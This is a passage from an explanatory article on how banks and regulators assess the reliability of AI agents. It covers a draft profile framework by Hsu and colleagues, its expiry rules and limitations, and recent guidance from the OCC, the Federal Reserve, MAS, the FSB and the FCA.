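Suppose an outside assessor has verified the execution agent's tier, actions and controls, but the fund manager has only written down its domain. The headline level is then Level 1, the lowest of the individual levels. This rule seems right for economic agents, because controls are much easier to test than market conditions, and a firm could otherwise advertise only what was easy to test. The individual levels stay visible, so a broker that cares mainly about controls can still see that they reached Level 3.

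### When the claim lapses

Under the draft, these changes would ordinarily void a profile, the document that records the claim:

- expansion to a new operational design domain
- a new class of action with more serious consequences
- removal of a critical control
- new access
- new paths by which agents can delegate to one another
- a change to the model, or to the software around it, that could alter the behaviour tested.

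The draft's two worked examples are a programming agent and an agent that sorts money-laundering alerts. Both have profiles that expire after one month, or sooner if there is a material change. The six-month expiry of the purchasing agent's domain is long by that standard. Hsu and colleagues also suggest a stricter alternative, in which a profile lapses automatically after a set number of days unless the bank renews it with fresh information.

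A short validity period conflicts with the need for a long record. The purchasing agent places about 87 orders in a month, and even if all of them are good, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3.4%. If nothing has changed, the manufacturer can reasonably add each month's record to the previous ones. After a change of model, it has to decide how much of the old evidence still counts. Hsu and colleagues also leave open which changes require a full new evaluation.

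They acknowledge several further limitations:

- A profile describes one moment, while agents and their surroundings keep changing.
- Test environments leave out some of the complexity of real operations.
- Banks assess themselves at Levels 1 and 2, and both banks and vendors have an incentive to classify their agents favourably.
- Measures of how carefully staff review an agent's proposals need calibration, and safeguards against managers using them to punish people.
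- A faulty claim about a shared platform undermines the profile of every agent built on it.
- A profile covers operational reliability, and not fairness, legal compliance or cybersecurity.

The draft by Hsu and colleagues has no field results yet, so they plan trials in which banks write profiles for real agents and then test them. They would count the tests as a success if the findings surprised the banks, for example by revealing documented controls that nobody had switched on. They also want to know which measures best predict real incidents, but this requires a record of incidents, which does not yet exist.

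### What supervisors ask for

American banks have long had official guidance on checking their models. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued a new version, known as SR 26-2. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's bulletin on the guidance (2026) added that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of such systems. Banks were still expected to test them. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected other risk-management practices to cover these systems.

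On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its examiners. One of its six parts, assurance, covers evidence that controls still work. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) lists simulated attacks, tests in which one language model judges another's output, audits and independent challenge. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that one-time validation may not be enough for systems whose behaviour varies or changes with an update. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

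The Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr made similar points in a speech in Milan on 16 November. He said that developers struggle to make their models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable", according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Replicability matters for evidence because an assessor who can't reproduce a result can't check it. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports that Barr, who was giving his own views, also called for technical limits on agents and explicit proof of consent for each action.

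Three days later Chia Der Jiun, the head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), said that agents with more discretion and impact need stronger assurance. The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* reports that MAS is developing a protocol that would give banks information about an agent's mandate, origins and reliability. A bank could then set terms for each agent, but somebody would still have to produce evidence that the agent is reliable.

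Large American banks doubt that such evidence is good enough yet. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for them, argued in November that agents should not have access to customers' accounts because risk management for agents is not "sufficiently developed", according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. The Institute's main worry is prompt injection. Random test runs are unlikely to measure this risk well because an attacker chooses the input.

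The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, published recommended practices in October. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that these practices include assessing each use's risks at the start and afterwards, because an agent's capabilities can change when it gains a tool or receives a new prompt.

In Britain and the EU, the share-execution agent would fall under existing rules on algorithmic trading. In 2025, the FCA found that some trading firms had tested their algorithms in too few market conditions. A fund would repeat that mistake if it offered 3,000 clean runs from a calm month as proof that its agent was ready for a crisis.
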